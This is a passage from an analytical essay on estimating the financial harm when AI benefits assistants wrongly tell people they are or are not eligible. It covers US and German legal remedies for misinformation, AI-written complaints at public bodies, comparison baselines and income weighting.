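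Multiplying the 60% by the 50% can overstate how many people lose money. Suppose 5,000 of the 10,000 people would have claimed successfully without the false "no". They may be keener to claim than the rest, and so less likely to believe the false "no". If 40% of them follow it and 80% of the others do, the average is still 60%, but only 2,000 people lose money instead of 3,000. A field experiment, or an audit that uses claims records, avoids this problem by measuring the fall in claims directly.

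When an assistant leaves information out, people have no false answer to follow, so *f* × *k* becomes the rise in payments when someone supplies the missing information. In the Louisiana trial of notices about WIC, that rise was about four percentage points.

### How far off could the $5.8 million be?

The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their original values.

| Input | Low and high values | Total |
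|---|---|---|
| False "no" rate | 5% to 20% | $2.9 million to $11.6 million |
| Share who follow it | 25% to 75% | $2.4 million to $7.2 million |
| Share who would have received the benefit | 30% to 70% | $3.5 million to $8.1 million |
| Months lost | 3 to 24 | $1.9 million to $15.4 million |

The total is about $240,000 with all four inputs at their lowest and about $54 million with all four at their highest. Those extremes are unlikely, because every guess would have to be wrong in the same direction. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value and the errors are independent, a rough calculation on a logarithmic scale gives a combined range of $0.9 million to $15 million. About half of that uncertainty comes from the number of months, so an evaluator with a limited budget should probably start by finding out how long people stay away.

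Nine months is at least plausible. Eligible families not enrolled in WIC had a 4.0% chance of joining in any month. If people who get a false "no" return at that rate and stay eligible for a year, they lose an average of 9.7 months of benefits.

The $214 could be too low or too high. It is an average per recipient, so if each person put off claiming would have claimed for a household of two, the total doubles to $11.6 million. But the people whose decisions change may be entitled to less than average, as the extra enrollees in Pennsylvania were. Reducing the $214 by 25% lowers the total to $4.3 million.

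### When late claimants get arrears

Some benefits pay arrears to people who claim late, but SNAP benefits start from the application date, so ordinary backdating wouldn't recover any of the $5.8 million.

Even generous backdating can leave a loss, as it did in *Schweiker v. Hansen*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1981. In June 1974, Hansen asked a Social Security field representative whether she could get mother's insurance benefits. He wrongly told her that she couldn't, and he didn't suggest a written application, although the agency's manual told staff to recommend one to anyone unsure of their eligibility. Hansen learned the truth in May 1975, applied and received 12 months of backdated benefits, the legal maximum.

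Those arrears seem to cover her 11-month delay. But if she had claimed in June 1974, she would also have received up to 12 months of arrears, and she argued that she should get them. If she had been eligible for that long, the wrong answer cost her about 11 months of benefits.

In general, suppose a program backdates claims by up to *b* months. Someone has already been eligible for *a* months when they ask, and a false "no" delays their claim by *d* months. If they stay eligible, the number of months they lose is

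min(*a*, *b*) − min(*a*, *b* − *d*).

With a 12-month backdating limit and a nine-month delay, a person who became eligible on the day they asked the assistant loses nothing. Someone who had already been eligible for six months loses three months of entitlement, and someone who had been eligible for a year or more loses all nine. An evaluator who subtracts the backdating limit from the delay will therefore miss many of the losses.

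The Supreme Court ruled against Hansen. The decision, reprinted in the Social Security Administration's *SSR 81-29c* (1981), rests mainly on the courts' duty to respect the conditions that Congress sets for spending public money. Congress required an application, and the agency's regulations required it to be in writing. The staff manual had no legal force, so the official's failure to follow it didn't change the result. The Court added that the mistake hadn't led Hansen to do, or fail to do, anything that she "could not correct at any time". That was true only in that she could apply once she found out, and by then she had lost months of benefits. Two justices dissented, and the Court left open whether worse conduct by an official could have changed the outcome.

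### The US rule on official misinformation

Congress later created a remedy for cases like Hansen's. According to the Federal Register (1994), a 1989 law required the agency to backdate a claim if wrong information from one of its employees had stopped the person from applying sooner.

The Social Security Administration's *Deemed Filing Date Based on Misinformation* gives the example of a widow who asks about benefits at 60. An employee wrongly tells her that she must be 62, so she waits two years. Under the rule, if she can show what happened, the agency treats her claim as filed on the date of the wrong answer or the date she met all the other requirements, whichever is later.

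The person must have asked specifically about eligibility, and an employee acting in an official capacity must have given the wrong information. General leaflets, news reports and information from other government agencies don't count. The agency won't accept the person's word alone. It prefers written evidence, such as its own record of a call, but will consider a statement from a neighbor who came along to the office.

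Omissions can also count as misinformation. The Social Security Administration's staff manual section *GN 00204.008 Misinformation* (2023) gives the example of a caller who supports a disabled daughter on a monthly Social Security payment. The employee correctly says that the caller's income is too high for SSI, but doesn't mention that the daughter might qualify. Claimants have to prove their case, but staff should decide in their favor unless there is reasonable doubt or clear evidence against them.

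The rule covers Social Security's monthly benefits and SSI, but not SNAP or Medicare. It also helps only people who discover the mistake. Suppose it did cover the 3,000 people in the example, one in five of them discovered the mistake, and the agency accepted half of their claims. Together they would recover about $578,000, or 10% of the loss.

### Germany's remedy for failure to advise

German law gives everyone a right to advice from the responsible agency about their rights and duties under the Social Code, according to *Die Beratungspflicht gemäß § 14 SGB I* (2021), a briefing from the German parliament's research service. The advice must be correct, clear and complete, and a leaflet usually isn't enough.

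If an agency breaks this duty, the person can bring a claim that the social courts developed, the *sozialrechtlicher Herstellungsanspruch* (roughly, a claim to be put back in the right position). It has three conditions:

- The agency gave wrong advice or failed to give advice that it owed.
- This led the person to make a bad decision, such as applying late.
- The person lost something as a result, such as several months of benefits.

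The person doesn't have to show that anybody was negligent, although they lose the claim if their own gross negligence contributed to the loss. If the claim succeeds, the agency must treat them as if it had advised them properly.

Agencies also have to volunteer advice when a case is under way and an option is so clearly useful that any sensible person would presumably take it. *Grundsicherung für Arbeitsuchende* (2011), a ruling by the Bundessozialgericht, Germany's highest social court, concerned a jobcentre that hadn't told a claimant to reapply for unemployment benefit. But agencies don't have to find the best possible outcome for everybody, and they rarely have to advise on benefits that another agency runs. DGUV, the association of accident insurers, summarizes a 2014 ruling in which the same court limited arrears by applying the cap that already covered corrections of old decisions.

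### Would a chatbot's answer count?

None of these rules mentions chatbots, so the entries in the last two columns are predictions.

| | An official's false "no" | A false "no" from the agency's chatbot | A false "no" from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Schweiker v. Hansen* | Ordinary backdating only | Ordinary backdating only | Ordinary backdating only |
| US misinformation rule | Earlier filing date, with evidence | Probably nothing | Nothing |
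| German remedy | Lost benefits, up to the cap | Probably the same | Nothing from the agency |

The obstacle in the US rule is the word "employee". Social Security's telephone assistant answers individual questions, so using it is more like talking to staff than reading a leaflet. A recording would also provide the kind of evidence the agency prefers. But software isn't an employee in the ordinary sense, and the agency could argue that general answers from an automated system should be treated like its website, which the manual excludes. Someone who gets a "no" from the assistant should therefore ask a member of staff the same question. If the staff member repeats the mistake, the claimant may at least be protected from the date of that conversation.

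The German claim depends on the agency's conduct, so it fits cases involving chatbots better. An agency that sends people to a chatbot would struggle to argue that it isn't responsible for the answer, because it chose to advise them that way. A separate claim for damages under the German civil code fits less well because it applies only if a human intentionally or negligently broke an official duty.

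Businesses have already tried a similar excuse without success. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that a court in Hamm held a medical practice liable for its chatbot's false statements and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal reached a similar result about another company's chatbot. Both cases concerned businesses, so they are only limited evidence of how a court would treat a benefits agency. They also wouldn't help somebody who had asked ChatGPT and now wanted arrears from the agency, because the agency had no part in the answer.

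### Setting the gains against the losses

The $5.8 million leaves out everyone the assistant helped. To include them, suppose the 90,000 eligible people who didn't get a false "no" got a useful answer, which led 4% of them to make a successful claim they wouldn't otherwise have made. Suppose also that 100,000 ineligible people asked, the assistant told 10% of them that they qualified, and 60% of those applied only because of that answer.

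The costs below are the invented ones used earlier to decide when applying is worthwhile. An application costs the applicant $100 and the agency $150. False hope and the risk of having to repay money cost each ineligible applicant another $300 on average.

| Who is affected | Number | Effect on each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible people put off | 3,000 | −$1,826 | −$5,478,000 |
| Eligible people helped to claim | 3,600 | +$1,826 | +$6,573,600 |
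| Ineligible people led to apply | 6,000 | −$400 | −$2,400,000 |
| The agency, per extra application | 6,600 | −$150 | −$990,000 |

Eligible people gain about $1.1 million overall, but the failed applications turn this into a net loss of $2.3 million. Halving the false "yes" rate would save $1.65 million, while halving the false "no" rate would be worth about $2.5 million after the cost of processing the extra claims. The evaluator should publish all four rows, because readers can't tell from the net figure alone which error to fix.

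### Is false encouragement already straining public bodies?

The best UK evidence comes from complaints, which are easier than benefit claims for a chatbot to write from start to finish. Lewis (2026), in *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI*, reports that a Welsh council has noticed more complaints about social services that people probably wrote with AI. TechRadar's *Everyone's got a free lawyer* describes public bodies facing more and longer complaints without extra money to deal with them. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints* says that clear AI-written submissions can speed up a case. Others are far too long or cite invented laws, and some slow responses for everyone else.

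According to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *News from the Ombudsman* (2026), the service received 27,625 complaints in 2025-26, 33% more than a year earlier. Its *What are people complaining about?* puts the rise at 65% for benefits and tax. The ombudsman, Amerdeep Clarke, links the figures to failing services and a loss of public confidence. It would be a mistake to attribute the whole 65% to AI or to assume that the extra complaints are unfounded.

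Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, collected 84 cases in 11 countries where officials or other credible sources blamed AI for longer or more numerous requests. Nine concerned benefits and social protection. Because the researchers included only cases already blamed on AI, they don't claim to show how common the problem is or how much of it AI caused. They describe the effects so far as moderate.

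More cases at a benefits court don't necessarily mean longer waits. In the *Pressebericht 2025* (2026) of the Sozialgericht Duisburg, a German benefits court, the court's president attributes a jump in urgent cases largely to claimants' use of AI. Yet the court's backlog grew by only 4.4% in 2025, and the average case took 13.65 months, down from 14.8.

An evaluator judging whether the extra cases were worth bringing needs the success rate for those cases alone. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that the share of US federal civil cases brought by people without lawyers rose from a long-run average of 11% to 16.8%. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports that judges dismissed about 60% of such cases before AI and 63% since. If the number of other cases stayed constant, the number brought without lawyers rose by about 63%.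 If judges still dismissed 60% of the cases that people would have brought without AI, they must have dismissed roughly 68% of the extra ones for the combined dismissal rate to reach 63%.

So about a third of the extra cases survived, and some of those will have ended in a settlement. This estimate is very rough, and Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that Shah and Levy can't prove AI caused the rise. But the estimate suggests that a large rise in claims can include many worthwhile ones.

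False encouragement may do more damage through how governments respond to it. Schmitz and colleagues found that authorities had made it harder to submit a request in 14 of their 84 cases. Fees and in-person appointments are quick to introduce, but they deter poorer people and people with weaker digital skills most. If an agency responds to hopeless applications by adding an interview, some eligible people will give up, and the evaluator should count their losses as harm caused by the false "yes" answers.

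### What to compare the assistant with

The table of gains and losses assumes that people would have had no advice without the assistant. If half of the 100,000 eligible people would have got the benefit on their own, the assistant would raise the number who receive it from 50,000 to 50,600. These figures and the others below are invented.

| What people would otherwise have used | Eligible people who get the benefit | Difference the assistant makes |
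|---|---|---|
| No advice | 50,000 | +600 |
| A web search | 49,000 | +1,600 |
| A human adviser whom everyone can reach | 56,000 | −5,400 |
| A human adviser whom 30% can reach, and no advice for the rest | 51,800 | −1,200 |

The same assistant looks useful or harmful depending on the comparison. The third row, which critics of chatbots tend to have in mind, is often unrealistic. Vals AI reports hour-long waits on state phone lines, so many people will hang up. Human advisers also make mistakes, as the Los Angeles trial and the reviews of Social Security staff showed.

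The right comparison depends on the decision. An agency that plans to replace its phone line with a chatbot should compare the chatbot with the phone line as it actually works, including the callers who never get through. If the chatbot will be added to existing services, the agency should compare it with whatever people use now, which is increasingly ChatGPT or an AI summary above the search results. A developer deciding whether to correct an error should compare the current version with the corrected one.

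### Should losses to poorer people count for more?

The $5.8 million that people don't claim because of a false "no" stays with the government. If a dollar counts the same whoever has it, the claimants' loss and the government's saving cancel out, and the false "no" looks like an improvement because it saves people the time and trouble of applying. Hardly anyone would accept that conclusion about food benefits, which exist because lawmakers decided that the money does more good in the hands of people who are short of food.

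Economists often deal with this by giving each dollar a weight that falls as income rises:

weight = (reference income/person's income)^*η*.

If *η* is 0, a dollar counts the same for everyone. If it is 1, a dollar counts twice as much to someone with half the income. Suppose the 3,000 people put off have incomes of $12,000 a year and the 3,600 people helped have $18,000. With an *η* of 1 and $18,000 as the reference income, each dollar lost counts as $1.50. The losses rise to $8.2 million and the gains stay at $6.6 million, so the small net gain to eligible people becomes a net loss of $1.6 million.

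That pattern of incomes is plausible, because the Pennsylvania letters and the Dallas chatbot both seemed to help better-off people more. The value of *η* is a moral judgment that no experiment can settle, but an evaluator can calculate the weight at which the assistant starts to do eligible people more harm than good. Here that weight is 1.2, so the harm is greater if a dollar lost by someone the assistant put off matters at least 20% more than a dollar gained by someone it helped. Readers can then decide whether a lost dollar matters that much more.

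### Can one person's gain make up for another's loss?

Even with the right weights, adding up gains and losses treats people as interchangeable. An agency deciding whether to launch a chatbot has to do this to some extent, since any way of giving advice will fail somebody. Refusing to launch one that helps 3,600 people and puts 3,000 off claiming would also leave people without money they could have had.

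But a stranger's gain of $1,926 does not help a mother who loses the same amount because of a false "no". The US misinformation rule and the German legal claim both compensate the individual, regardless of how many other people got good advice from the same office. It therefore makes sense to use the net figure to decide whether to offer the service, and the full $5.8 million to decide how much the agency should spend on finding and repaying the people it misled.

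The net figure also does not justify leaving a known error in place. If the agency corrected the false "no" answers, it would prevent the 3,000 losses without giving up any of the 3,600 gains.
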